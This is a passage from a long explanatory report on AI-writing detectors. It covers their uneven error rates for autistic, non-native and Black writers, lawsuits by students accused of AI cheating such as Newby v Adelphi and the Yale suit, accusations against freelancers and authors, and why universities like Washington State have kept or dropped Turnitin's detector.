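The likely-autistic posts were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. So the researchers repeated the test on 33,216 posts, each cut to exactly 300 words. The detector flagged 1.7% of the likely-autistic posts and 1.2% of the others, and the odds ratio rose to 1.5, so the difference in length can't account for the gap.

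The absolute gap is small, at four or five extra flags per thousand posts, compared with 560 per thousand essays in the TOEFL experiment. It could still matter to a student who submits many assignments, if the same writing habits trigger the detector each time.

The main weakness is how Chambers and Kelley identified autistic writers. Some people who post in autism forums aren't autistic, and some autistic people post only in general ones. Chambers and Kelley removed many posts by relatives and excluded anyone from the general group who had also posted in the autism forums. They argue that the remaining mistakes probably hide part of the true difference. That is reasonable if the mistakes are random, but the forums also differ in subject, which may have affected the detector's results.

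It is also unclear which features of the text the detector responded to. Perplexity was about the same in the two groups, or slightly higher in the likely-autistic posts, so the usual explanation for non-native writers, that their wording is more predictable, doesn't fit.

Results for this detector also vary widely between studies. It flagged under 2% of these Reddit posts, *Who Writes What* gives a rate of 6.6% for one version on a standard collection of human texts, and Park and colleagues found that it flagged 93% of old academic manuscripts. All three figures use a threshold of 0.5. The kind of writing may explain some of the difference. Another possible cause, though this is only a guess, is a programming error. The detector outputs one probability for "real" and another for "fake", so a program that read the wrong one would turn 7% into 93%. The uncertainty about the detector's basic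 error rate is far larger than the gap between the two groups of Reddit users.

Chambers and Kelley warn that biased detectors could expose schools to discrimination lawsuits. Their experiment would be weak evidence in a case about a current product, because it tested only one detector, which was already several years old.

### Race, and suspicion without a detector

In a 2023 survey by Madden and colleagues, which Chambers and Kelley cite, 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. Black teenagers were about twice as likely to report this as white or Latino teenagers.

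The survey measured accusations reported by the teenagers themselves. An accusation can begin with a detector, but also with a teacher who thinks an essay is too good or doesn't sound like the student. Even when a detector is involved, the teacher usually decides which essays to check and whether to believe the student's explanation.

A detector with identical error rates for everyone can therefore produce unequal results. Suppose it flags 1% of honest essays, and a teacher checks every essay by one group of students but only half of the essays by another. The first group will receive twice as many false flags per essay written. Tests of the detector would show no difference between the groups, and replacing it with a fairer one wouldn't help. The gap in the survey could also come from differences between schools, if those with more Black students use detectors more or discipline students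 more readily. The survey result fits either explanation, as well as a detector that makes more mistakes on Black students' writing.

To tell them apart, researchers need to run detectors on writing by students whose race is known, and separately record which students teachers choose to check. Work on the first task has begun. *BAID* (2025), a benchmark for detector bias, covers demographic groups, dialect, age, grade level and several other characteristics, and describes earlier research on the subject as sparse.

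People can also be wrong when they suspect AI writing. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge, without a detector, whether essays were written by people or AI; about half were AI-written. Of the essays the officers thought were more likely AI, GPTZero classified 67.8% as AI, so by that standard nearly a third of their suspicions were wrong. The officers also gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and for whether AI had actually written them.

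Personal judgment may disadvantage some of the same people that detectors do. Chambers and Kelley describe an admissions officer whose list of signs of AI writing closely resembled published descriptions of autistic people's narrative style. A school that replaces detectors with teachers' instincts could still have the disparity but no longer be able to measure it.

### Which detectors show a disparity?

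The comparisons between groups of writers cover only a few products, and some of those have changed since.

| Detector | Writers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, March 2023 | TOEFL writers and American eighth-graders | 61% and 5% flagged |
| Turnitin, 2023 | English learners and native speakers | Gap under 300 words, no significant gap above |
| ETS's own GRE detectors, 2024 | Non-native and native speakers | No bias found |
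| GPTZero, used on admissions essays | International and domestic applicants | No evidence of a gap |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector | Likely-autistic and other Reddit users | 1.9% and 1.5% flagged |

None of these comparisons include Pangram or Copyleaks. Pangram's very low average error rate limits how many people it can wrongly flag in total, but doesn't show which writers it wrongly flags most often. The evidence on Turnitin comes from the company and doesn't include a comparison on full-length university work.

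Old detectors also remain in use under new names. When Chambers and Kelley tried a second free detector, its scores matched those from OpenAI's 2019 detector to two decimal places. The website was probably running the same model, so a teacher who pastes an essay into a free tool may unknowingly be relying on a detector built for GPT-2.

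## What happens to people who are falsely accused?

A person falsely accused of using AI usually has to show they wrote the work themselves, and few people have a good way to do that. Some clear their names within weeks, while others lose grades, a year of study or a job. American students who sue have had little success so far. Orion Newby, a student in New York, won in January 2026, but the judge ruled on how his university had treated him and didn't decide whether AI detectors work.

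### Newby's case, from flag to appeal

Newby entered Adelphi University, a private institution on Long Island, in August 2024. He is autistic and had joined Bridges, a program that offers tutoring and other support to students with disabilities. According to the judge's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026), a Bridges tutor helped him with a history essay that he submitted that November. Turnitin's detector scored the essay as 100% AI-written. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero and reported Newby to the university's academic integrity officer, Michael LaCombe.

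Turnitin tells schools that its result "should not be used as the sole basis for adverse actions", according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). Oelze could say he had followed this advice. According to court papers cited by Newsday, a Long Island newspaper, he had never seen a higher score but didn't treat it as conclusive. He thought the essay was too advanced for a first-year student, and doubted that one would write "apostolic journeys". The essay also strayed from the focus of the course, lacked required details and referred to works he hadn't assigned. These are reasonable grounds for suspicion. But a tutor's help could explain the polished prose, and a professor who has just seen a score of 100% may find every other sign more convincing than he or she would have otherwise.

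Newby and Oelze disagree about what Newby said when they met. Oelze wrote that Newby denied using AI but admitted using Grammarly, a writing assistant that can correct grammar or generate text. Newby says he told Oelze that his tutors had helped him with grammar, but that he never said he had used Grammarly.

Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT, and both reported a 0% chance of AI writing. LaCombe nevertheless notified Newby on 3 December that he was responsible for a violation and had to attend a plagiarism workshop. The penalty was light, but a second offense could have led to suspension or expulsion.

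The next day Oelze emailed Newby that he had expected LaCombe's office to study the file and reach its own decision, but that the system seemed to treat students as responsible unless they objected again. He suggested that Newby reply briefly, repeating that he hadn't used AI. Newby appealed, and two days later LaCombe turned him down, writing that a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

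### What the judge reviewed

Newby sued in July 2025 under Article 78, a New York procedure for challenging the decisions of public bodies and some private ones, including universities. The procedure limited Marber to deciding whether Adelphi had acted arbitrarily, meaning without a sound basis in reason or regard for the facts, and whether it had substantially followed its own rules, so the judge could not retry the accusation.

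On 28 January 2026 she annulled the finding and ordered Adelphi to remove it from Newby's record. In her best-known words, the accusation and the failed appeal were "without valid basis and devoid of reason". She based this on Oelze's email, which she thought undermined the accusation. This is the weakest part of her reasoning, because Oelze was telling Newby how to object and didn't say he had changed his mind.

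Marber's other reasons, which concern Adelphi's rules, are stronger. The university's Student Bill of Rights promised accused students an adviser of their choice, and Newby didn't get one. LaCombe hadn't considered the results from the two other detectors. He had also ruled on the appeal against his own decision, which in Marber's view made the right to appeal meaningless. Adelphi argued that a separate academic integrity code governed the case, but she found that both sets of rules applied.

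Marber didn't rule that Turnitin's detector is unreliable, although Newby's lawsuit argued that it was. She even faulted Adelphi for ignoring the output of two detectors. She also didn't decide who wrote the essay, so CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* is wrong to report that the court found he hadn't used AI to cheat. Inside Higher Ed's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) calls Marber a federal judge, but she sits on the New York Supreme Court, which is a state trial court despite its name. Other courts may find her reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

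The two ignored results could have mattered, as a hypothetical case shows. Suppose AI writes a fifth of all essays, and a detector that flags 85% of AI essays and 1% of human ones flags this essay. The chance that AI wrote it is 96%. Now suppose two other detectors, whose errors are independent, each miss 30% of AI essays and almost never flag human ones. If neither flags the essay, the chance falls to 66%. If the first detector also wrongly flags 5% of essays by heavily tutored students, rather than 1%, the chance for such a student falls to 28%. Adelphi's code required guilt to be more likely than not (a preponderance of the evidence), so considering the extra results could have reversed the decision.

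### Students who lost or are still waiting

US courts have historically been reluctant to overturn schools' academic integrity decisions, as Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) points out. Haishan Yang's case is more typical than Newby's. The University of Minnesota expelled Yang, a PhD student, for allegedly using AI in a doctoral exam. According to the law firm Steptoe, the accusation was based not on a detector but on a professor's judgment that the answers didn't match Yang's earlier writing style and included ideas his classes hadn't covered.

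A federal court dismissed Yang's suit against several university officials in October 2025. It found that he had received due process because he had detailed notice of the allegations, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence and a chance to appeal. That ruling did not require the judge to decide whether Yang had used AI.

Newby won and Yang lost, but both judges mainly examined whether the procedure was fair. A falsely accused student may therefore have no remedy in court if the university followed its rules carefully.

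The facts are harder to judge in a suit against Yale. Thierry Rignol, a French entrepreneur, had paid $208,500 in tuition for an executive MBA, according to eDiscovery Today's *The Yale AI-Cheating Dispute That Turned into a Big Lawsuit* (2026). In spring 2024 he took a self-timed, four-hour, open-book exam that banned the internet and AI. A teaching assistant singled out his exam from 72, partly because of its length. It was 30 pages long, and almost all the others were under 20, according to the court order quoted in Libertarian Guide's *No Preliminary Injunction for Yale MBA Student Suing Over Discipline*.

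A professor ran Rignol's answers through GPTZero only after this, and it rated several as likely AI-written. The professor also found that one answer overlapped substantially with ChatGPT's response to the same question, and that Rignol had done relatively poorly on the question where AI was least useful. The overlap would be strong evidence of AI use if other students' answers overlapped much less, but a standard exam question may have a standard answer.

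Rignol says that he wrote everything himself and that GPTZero is biased against non-native English speakers. An early version of GPTZero was among the seven detectors that flagged most of the TOEFL essays in 2023, but a later test on admissions essays found no evidence of that bias.

Yale suspended Rignol for one year after its honor committee found him liable for "not being forthcoming" rather than for using AI. Administrators had asked him several times for the Word file behind the PDF he had submitted, but he didn't explain that he had used Apple Pages instead of Word until his hearing in November 2024. He sent the Pages file an hour after the hearing and learned of the committee's finding that evening. Later that month, the committee decided that he had also broken the exam rules and gave him an F. A student who is innocent of using AI could receive the same suspension for responding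 badly to the investigation.

Rignol sued in February 2025. His claims include breach of contract and discrimination, and he alleges that officials pressured him to confess, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia* (2025). In March the court let Yale examine his laptop and other devices, as Keller (2025) reports in *Yale Can Examine Student's Electronics In AI Cheating Probe*. In April the court refused to let him sue anonymously.

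In May the judge declined to reinstate the Yale student in time to graduate with his class. According to Mealey's *Judge Won't Enjoin Suspension In Yale Student AI Cheating Case* (2025), the judge reasoned that reinstatement wouldn't exonerate the student or repair his reputation, so the student hadn't shown harm that an injunction could prevent. The ruling didn't settle whether he had cheated. By August 2026 the suit had grown to 13 counts and was still far from trial.

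A student sued the University of Michigan anonymously in federal court in February 2026, arguing that staff mistook traits linked to her disabilities for signs of AI use (complaint summarized in El-Yaouti, 2026, *University of Michigan Student Sues, Claims AI Accusations Stemmed From Disability*). She has generalized anxiety disorder and obsessive-compulsive disorder, and says they are why she writes in a formal tone with meticulous structure and becomes distressed when people confront her in person.

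She denies using AI for any of the five or more disputed essays. The university put her on academic probation and withheld a grade, which she says prevented her from graduating. The US Department of Education dismissed her earlier civil rights complaint in January 2025, and the university hadn't publicly responded to the lawsuit when El-Yaouti wrote in late February 2026. The reported evidence against her is her style and behavior, with no mention of a detector. A ruling in her favor could therefore also affect universities that don't use detectors.

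### Students cleared without a lawsuit

Universities sometimes clear students they have falsely accused. In April 2023 USA Today reported that a professor at the University of California, Davis, had failed William Quarterman's history exam after GPTZero flagged it. The university cleared him, but he described having panic attacks in the meantime. It also cleared Louise Stivers, whose work Turnitin had flagged, but she told Rolling Stone that year that she would still have to disclose the investigation when she applied to law school.

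*Do AI Detectors Work?* (Davalos and Yin, 2024) describes an autistic student named Olmsted, whose professor said that a detector had flagged her work at least twice. She called the accusation "a punch in the gut". After she disputed it with the professor and a student coordinator, the professor changed her grade but warned that another flag would count as plagiarism. Such a warning makes the next false flag more dangerous than the first for a student whose natural style triggers the detector.

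ABC, Australia's public broadcaster, reported in October 2025 that Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The university called the figures overstated, but said it had dismissed about a quarter of referrals after investigating. A nursing student told ABC that it took six months to clear her name. Her transcript showed "results withheld" while she was applying for graduate jobs.

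The dismissals don't measure how often the university accused innocent students, because investigators may dismiss a weak case against a student who used AI or uphold a case against one who didn't.

### The cost of proving innocence

Newby's mother told Newsday that the family spent a six-figure sum on lawyers to overturn a finding whose immediate penalty was a workshop. Marber cleared Newby's record but denied his other requests, including reimbursement of tuition, fees and costs, so few students could afford a similar challenge even if they won.

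The distress often begins before any penalty. Newby, who was in his first semester of college, said he "thought at first I was going to get arrested". Later he worried that his time at Adelphi was over.

Accused students have to find evidence that they didn't use AI. Newby had tutors who had worked with him, and his mother recalled notebooks full of his handwritten notes. A result from a second detector is easier to get but much less informative, since that detector also infers authorship from style. Dated drafts are better evidence because they record how the text developed, although a student could fake a convincing history by slowly retyping a chatbot's essay.

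Students who accept ordinary help with their writing may have more to explain if they are accused. Muhlbauer's *Writing Under Surveillance* describes a student at LaGuardia, a community college in New York, whose instructor thought a paper was too clean to be the student's own because it didn't match the student's spoken English. The student acknowledged revising the paper with Grammarly. That could be an innocent explanation for the polish, but an already suspicious instructor might take it as a confession.

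After the accusation, Olmsted began working in Google Docs, which keeps a history of edits, and recording her screen while she wrote. She also tried to change her vocabulary and sentence structure. These precautions take time away from the work, and students who have only heard about false accusations may adopt them too.

The damage depends heavily on what the school does after a flag. James Brusseau, a philosophy professor at Pace University, told Newsday that if a falsely accused student just has to redo the assignment under supervision, the student will perform well "and things will be fine". That is probably too optimistic for someone who gets anxious when watched, but a supervised rewrite would have cost far less than a lawsuit, and Newby had offered to rewrite his essay.

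### How common are false accusations?

Nobody has counted the people falsely accused because of AI detectors. Multiplying a detector's false positive rate by the number of human-written essays it checks gives an estimate of false flags, but not of false accusations, because a teacher may ignore a flag, raise it quietly or start a formal case. Many informal accusations leave no record. Even with complete records, a researcher would need to know who wrote each essay to tell which accusations were false.

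The closest thing to a count of false accusations is the 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused, though some of them may have been guilty and unwilling to admit it. In a January 2026 survey by the American Association of Colleges and Universities and Elon University, 73% of professors said they had dealt with academic integrity problems involving students' use of AI, according to Newsday. That figure doesn't show how many of those students had broken a rule.

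Lawsuits are easier to count but far less representative. GradPilot's *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) lists six in the United States that followed accusations based on a detector. Newby's lawyer said many parents had contacted his firm about similar problems. Legal costs like the Newbys' make the number of lawsuits a very poor measure of the number of accusations.

### Authors and freelancers

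Professional writers face similar accusations from editors, clients and readers, usually without a hearing or appeal. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) reports that Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years of experience, sent a writing sample to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged it as AI-written. McGraw says she wrote all of it herself.

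The client hired someone else. She paid McGraw for the samples and told NPR that she had based her choice on experience and fit, but McGraw believes she lost the job because of the flags. Neither account is easy to check, and a freelancer has no right to know why a client chose another writer.

To satisfy detection software, McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions, has given up the em dash, and sometimes leaves out commas so that her prose will look less consistent. These changes make her work slightly worse by her own standards, and her next client may not use the software.

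Published authors can also be falsely accused over their old work, since anyone can run it through a detector. In late 2022 the science blogger Janelle Shane tested passages from her own 2019 book, and a detector reported 98.7% confidence that a machine had written one of them. According to NPR, this may be because the book was in a language model's training data, a problem that unpublished manuscripts don't have.

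A critic can also search a writer's archive for the passage that looks most like AI writing. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer writes that someone accused him of using AI in a post from about a year earlier, after Pangram labeled one section 100% AI-written. He got the same result when he ran the test, but says he publishes nothing that AI has written or edited. His accuser may have tested only that post. But at the 1 in 10,000 false positive rate that Pangram has advertised, a person who tested 5,000 human-written passages would have a 39% chance of getting at least one false flag, if the errors were independent.

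Repeating a test doesn't always settle the argument. A research paper that used Pangram identified three Wall Street Journal opinion articles as AI-generated. James Taranto, an editor at the Journal, ran them through Pangram's website himself, and Requarth quotes his results in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*.

| Author of the article | Label in the researchers' database | Taranto's result |
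|---|---|---|
| Blum | Mixed | 100% human |
| Spencer | AI | 44% AI, 56% human |
| Saphier | Mixed | 100% AI |

Spencer said he didn't use AI, and Blum said he used ChatGPT to check grammar but didn't paste in its output. Taranto's results changed between runs, which shows why one run of a detector is a poor basis for naming someone in public. He concluded that the inconsistency discredits any accusation based on Pangram, but that goes too far, because Pangram has done well in large independent tests and a new version of the software could explain the changes.

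The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, warned in May 2026 that a false positive can cost an author a contract and a reputation. It compared the atmosphere around detectors to "witch hunts". Semafor's *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (2026) reports that people credit Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal, though it doesn't suggest that the flag was false.

Neil Clarke, who runs the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when AI-written stories led him to close submissions temporarily. Clarke doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors, but he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR that suspect submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". His approach protects writers' reputations, but writers who never learn that a detector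 flagged their story can't dispute it.

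## Why do schools and universities rely on detectors, and why have some stopped?

Many universities got an AI detector without seeking one out, when Turnitin added it in April 2023 to the plagiarism checker they already paid for. Teachers used it because they suspected widespread cheating and had no other quick way to check an essay. The universities that have since switched it off mostly cite false accusations, bias and cost. Others have kept a detector or adopted a more accurate one, so universities with opposite policies may be judging different products.

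### How detectors reached the classroom

Turnitin gave its customers less than 24 hours' notice of its AI detector and at first no way to turn it off, according to Vanderbilt University's *Guidance on AI detection and why we're disabling Turnitin's AI detector* (2023). It also told them little about how the detector worked, except that it looked for patterns common in AI writing. A university could therefore have the detector running on its students' essays before anyone there had tested it or decided how to respond to a high score.

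Some staff welcomed AI detection. In Sam Houston State University's *Impact of AI Writing Tools*, the historian Jadwiga Biskupska praised "the way it was immediately integrated into Turnitin".

Teachers are more likely to use a detector when it is built into software they already use. Colleges often connect Turnitin to their learning management system, the website where students hand in work and teachers grade it. Turnitin then scans every assignment by default, according to CalMatters' *In California, Colleges Pay a Steep Price for Faulty AI Detectors* (2025). Wendy Brill-Wynkoop, a photography professor at College of the Canyons, had largely stopped using the plagiarism checker and searched Google for suspicious phrases instead. She found herself checking the reports again once they appeared in the system where she read her students' papers.

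AI scores reach teachers in the same way. Pangram's detector works with Canvas, Blackboard, Moodle and Brightspace, the main learning management systems, according to Pangram's *AI detection for higher education*. Sharkey writes in *AI Detectors in College Classrooms* (2026) that colleges are increasingly connecting Turnitin and Pangram to Canvas assignments.

A teacher who checks only suspicious essays is testing a group in which AI use is probably common. Scanning every essay by default adds students nobody had reason to doubt, which lowers the rate of AI use in the group, so a larger share of the flags will be false. But the University of Chicago, which gives its instructors access to Pangram, sees a benefit in scanning everyone. Its *Navigating Academic Integrity in the AI Landscape* points out that doing so guards against an instructor's bias in choosing whom to check. Instructors who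 use Pangram through Canvas can't check selectively, because it scans all submissions.

The detector was also a fairly small addition to an existing bill. California State University paid an extra $163,000 for AI detection in 2025, about 15% of the more than $1.1 million it spent on Turnitin that year. Most of its campuses had licensed the plagiarism checker since 2014. Approving an add-on like this is much easier than choosing a new vendor.

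Colleges' Turnitin bills have grown. College of the Canyons paid less than $6,500 in 2005 and almost $47,000 in 2025. CalMatters traced more than $15 million in purchases by 57 Californian institutions, most of it for plagiarism checking. Cal Poly San Luis Obispo, the only California State campus that had left Turnitin, did so because too few of its faculty used the software to justify the price. Administrators at three other institutions defended their licenses but told the reporters that they didn't use Turnitin in their own courses.

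### What teachers are up against

Roberto Serrano, an economist at Brown University, allowed a take-home midterm for the first time in spring 2026. The average score was 96, compared with the 60s to the 80s in earlier years, and nearly half the class got 100. Svrluga (2026) reports in *An Ivy League professor suspected AI cheating, so he decided to fight* that ChatGPT solved one problem by an odd, convoluted route and that numerous students had done the same. Serrano could think of no explanation other than "massive cheating".

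He is very probably right about the class. But a score of 100 doesn't show whether a particular student cheated, and a professor has to grade students one at a time. Teachers who are sure that cheating is common, and unsure who is doing it, will naturally want a tool that puts a number next to each name. (A style-based detector would have been little help with a mathematics exam.)

The problem goes well beyond one class. England's higher education regulator and the charity Advance HE gathered the views of 244 staff and 91 students from at least 127 institutions. *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (Goldbach, 2026) reports their conclusion that students could use AI to complete many unsupervised assessments to a high standard with little engagement, sometimes in minutes. This is evidence that students have the opportunity, but it gives little indication of how many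 take it.

Estimates of actual cheating are already dated. *AI Is Killing Higher Ed. Here's How to Save It* (Kumar, 2026) cites the largest study so far, published in *Science*, which put the rate at 9% using data from spring 2024, when chatbots wrote noticeably worse essays than they do now. In a British survey from December 2024, 88% of undergraduates said they had used AI on assignments, but only 18% said they had submitted work containing AI-generated text, and some of those may have had permission.

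Grading chatbot essays also wastes teachers' time. For this reason, Rachael Zeleny, who directs the writing program at the University of Baltimore, recommended an app called Brisk to her instructors (Tiku, 2026, *These teachers fight AI cheating with classes that force students to show*). Brisk tracks what students do as they write, which gives teachers more information than a finished essay does. A detector's score takes even less effort to get because it doesn't require the student's cooperation.

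### How a score becomes the verdict

Detection vendors warn customers not to rely on a score alone. Pangram describes its product as "a decision-support tool, not an enforcement mechanism". Turnitin told teachers to take the predictions "with a big grain of salt" when it launched its detector, according to the University of Kansas's *Why you should use caution with AI detectors*. Kansas tells its staff that the tool provides "information, not an indictment".

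The warnings are sensible but hard to obey, because a teacher often has little other evidence. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism checkers, recalls that a matched sentence and a publication date settled a plagiarism hearing. In an AI case, the detector's percentage may be the most definite evidence available.

Percentages can also look more informative than they are. NPR (2025) reports that a teacher messaged Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, a screenshot from a detector that gave a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Ostovitz says the work was hers. Taken literally, the figure means she probably hadn't used AI, though the two decimal places make it look like a careful measurement.

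Instructors sometimes act on a flag alone, without making a formal accusation. At Saint Joseph's University in Philadelphia, a professor made a student revise an essay that Turnitin had flagged, although the student insisted that she hadn't used AI. Janco, who helped her revise it, told the student newspaper, The Hawk, that "she had to rewrite it for no reason" (*University removes AI detection feature from Turnitin*).

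Psychologists call the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence "automation bias." In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, people performed a simulated flight task with a computer that was usually right. They sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted other instruments that were always right. Teachers have no always-accurate instrument to check a detector against, which could make the bias worse. But the experiment doesn't show how often teachers trust detectors too much, because judging essays is very different from a simulated flight task.

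In the most relevant research on teachers, however, Grace Li and colleagues at the University of Chicago interviewed instructors there and found that they didn't rely on detectors alone. The instructors also considered a student's earlier work, the classroom context and, where they could, the writing process. They found detectors most useful for identifying specific points to discuss with a student, and least useful when the tool appeared to make a judgment they thought a teacher should make.

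These findings are preliminary and rely on instructors' own accounts of what they do. An instructor who looks at a student's earlier essays after seeing a score of 98% may believe the comparison was independent even if the score influenced it. Records of the evidence teachers submit when they accuse a student would be a better test, and Washington State University has published one figure of this kind.

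### The Washington State memo

On 11 February 2026, Bill Davis, a vice provost at Washington State, told instructors that the university had canceled Turnitin's AI detector. The university kept the plagiarism checker. Davis gave three reasons in *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors* (2026), and also cited the example of other universities, such as Michigan State and the University of Washington.

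Davis's first reason was the number of false flags. The university ran 148,547 assessments through Turnitin in fall 2024, and a 1% false positive rate would have meant "almost 1,485" false flags. Davis attributed a rate of 1 to 2% to Turnitin, but his source was another university's library guide, and the company itself claims less than 1%.

The estimate is somewhat too high because it treats every assessment as human-written, and it also leaves out the correct flags. If AI had written a fifth of the assessments and the detector had caught 85% of those, Turnitin would have flagged about 25,000 AI-written assessments, roughly 21 for each false flag. If AI had written 3.5%, the share that Turnitin reported in spring 2023, the ratio would have been only about three to one. A university could still decide that more than a thousand false flags a term are too many, but it should weigh them against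 the AI-written work that the detector catches.

Davis's second reason was that 33% of the AI cases before its hearing boards between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the accuser had submitted only a detector's result as evidence.

The boards could have cleared students for reasons other than innocence, so, as with the cases that Australian Catholic University dismissed, a third of the accused students were not necessarily innocent. The other 67% were not necessarily guilty either. Davis didn't give the number of cases, so the 33% could represent ten students or a hundred.

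The figure is much better evidence about the accusers. Washington State already prohibited instructors from using a detector as the sole basis for an accusation. If the rule applied throughout those years, instructors broke it in a third of the cases. That is hard to reconcile with the Chicago interviews, unless instructors who take cases to a hearing are less careful than average or Chicago's instructors are unusually careful. It also suggests that a written warning doesn't stop people from treating a score as proof.

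The hearing boards at least caught these cases. In The Atlantic, John Paul Rollert described the mistrust on American campuses and professors' emerging role as judges. Collins (2026), in *Moral Lessons From the Demoralized*, objects that Rollert never asks how reliable the professors' evidence is. The objection is a good one because a professor who decides alone, as at Saint Joseph's, has nobody to reject a case that rests on a detector score.

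The third reason was that only instructors could see the score, so students couldn't explain a problem before they were under suspicion. But if students could see the score, those who had used AI could keep editing until it fell.

Faculty objected to the decision in WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*, complaining that they had lost the tool mid-semester without warning or consultation. Some had used it as a "checkpoint" to decide when to compare a submission with the student's earlier writing. Faculty also pointed out that the memo relied heavily on a misuse that the rules already banned, and asked how the university had measured the "distress and anger" Davis had mentioned among students.

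They also noticed that the university was buying more AI products and encouraging people to use them, while giving teachers little help with the consequences. Programs that relied on online courses or long written assignments couldn't easily switch to in-class exams.

The reply conceded that faculty would have benefited from more notice, but said the university dropped the feature when it did because the subscription was up for renewal. On the misuse, it said that faculty generally don't use detectors as their only evidence. That may be true of most faculty even if a third of the hearing cases came from those who did.

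### Other universities that stopped

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023, after several months of testing and meetings with the company. It cited its estimate of 750 false flags, bias against non-native English speakers, and the lack of a detailed explanation of how the detector worked. It also had privacy concerns about sending students' work to other detection companies. These were good reasons at the time. Vanderbilt's prediction that detection would "only become harder" has held up less well, at least for essays that students submit straight from a chatbot.

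Baylor University in Texas let the feature expire that December because of "too much uncertainty", much of it about accuracy, according to the university's *Turnitin AI Expiration*.

The University of Waterloo in Canada followed in September 2025. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) lists unreliability, bias and a price in US dollars. In the university's tests, Turnitin labeled human-written text as 100% AI-generated more than once. These errors are worrying, although Waterloo didn't say how many texts it tested.

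Waterloo went too far when it added that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. The three studies it cited to show that detectors are unreliable date from 2023 and 2024, and Jabarian and Imas had published much better results for Pangram a month before Waterloo switched its detector off. A university can have good reasons to drop Turnitin's detector that don't apply to every detector.

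Curtin University in Australia disabled Turnitin's AI detection in January 2026, a month before Washington State did. Capilano University in Canada had never enabled the detector but ended its entire Turnitin license in April. It cited budget cuts first, then privacy, equity and doubts about the software's usefulness now that students have chatbots.

Arcadia University in Pennsylvania, unusually, gave up a detector it had wanted to keep. It decided to renew its Turnitin contract after a pilot in spring 2026 with 13 workshops. Turnitin then changed its terms to claim a permanent license to use student papers in developing products, including AI. On legal advice, Arcadia let the contract lapse, and the service ended in June. Nothing in its explanation suggests that staff had lost confidence in the detector's accuracy.

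### The case for keeping a detector

Teachers will still suspect students after a university cancels its detector, and their unaided judgment is often poor. Isley and colleagues tested admissions officers by comparing their judgments with GPTZero's results. By that measure, the officers were wrong in nearly a third of the cases where they suspected AI use and in 29.6% of those where they judged an essay more likely human.

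These figures allow a rough comparison with software. If exactly half of the essays were AI-written, the officers must have suspected about 72% of the AI essays and 34% of the human ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.1, lower than the 2.9 of the classifier that OpenAI withdrew for its low accuracy. Teachers may do better because they know their students and have seen their earlier work, or worse if they already distrust some of them.

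Davis mentioned research in which expert readers mistook at least 4% of human-written texts for AI. At that rate, an expert who read every essay would wrongly suspect at least four times as many honest students as a detector with a 1% false positive rate. Davis rightly concluded that suspicion alone can't justify a finding against a student, but the comparison also weakens the case for replacing a detector with human judgment.

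After a university drops its detector, teachers can still paste essays into a free website, which may run a model built to detect GPT-2 text. Arcadia University had given this as a reason to keep Turnitin, because having a detector in its existing software meant fewer uploads to "unvetted sites".

Honest students also have an interest in detection. On Serrano's exam at Brown, an honest score of 90 would have beaten the class average in any earlier year he described, but in 2026 it was six points below average. If employers or graduate schools compare these grades, unpunished cheating harms honest students, though far less visibly than a false accusation does.

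Supporters also argue that detectors deter cheating. In *Pangram Seems to Work and Students Don't Like It*, Reagle, a professor, analyzes written responses from one university course. Pangram flagged none of 278 responses from before ChatGPT as AI or mixed. In fall 2025 it flagged 42% of a sample of 50. In spring 2026, after Reagle had begun to enforce the rules, it flagged 6%.

A drop of that size is very unlikely to be chance, even in samples of 50. But some of it may reflect who stayed in the course. Reagle also reports that students dropped out, and those who had planned to use AI were probably the most likely to leave. Other students may have learned to disguise AI text well enough to get past Pangram. Reagle's teaching evaluations also got worse.

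An experiment gives weaker support for deterrence. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), all participants could use the same chatbot to write, but only one group was warned that detection software would check their text. The warning only slightly reduced how much of the text matched the chatbot's answers word for word. Less copying doesn't necessarily mean more thinking, since a writer can also reduce the match by paraphrasing those answers.

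Fear of detectors can push honest students toward AI. *AI Detection Pushed My Students to Use AI* (Maye, 2026) describes a student who began using AI only after she heard a rumor that em dashes trigger detectors. Jesse Stommel, who teaches writing at the University of Denver, told CalMatters that "deterrence doesn't actually work" and that trusting relationships do. He also says cheating rates have stayed largely flat since ChatGPT's release, which is hard to reconcile with Reagle's figures or Serrano's exam.

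The argument for using a detector as a checkpoint is stronger. Kumar, a philosopher, confronted a student about AI use, and the student sent a ChatGPT log to show that the chatbot had only commented on a first draft. Pangram labeled the supposed draft "100% AI". More importantly, the logged conversation had begun after Kumar's accusation, which would count against the student even if Pangram were wrong about the draft.

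Hao argues for training and responsible use instead of bans, and for rules that the whole institution agrees on, so that how a student is treated doesn't depend on which instructor reads the essay. The University of Chicago partly does this. It tells instructors who use Pangram to announce it in the syllabus, talk to the student, and never decide on a score alone, but it lets each instructor choose whether to use the tool. Its choice of detector follows the study by Jabarian and Imas, who are on its faculty.

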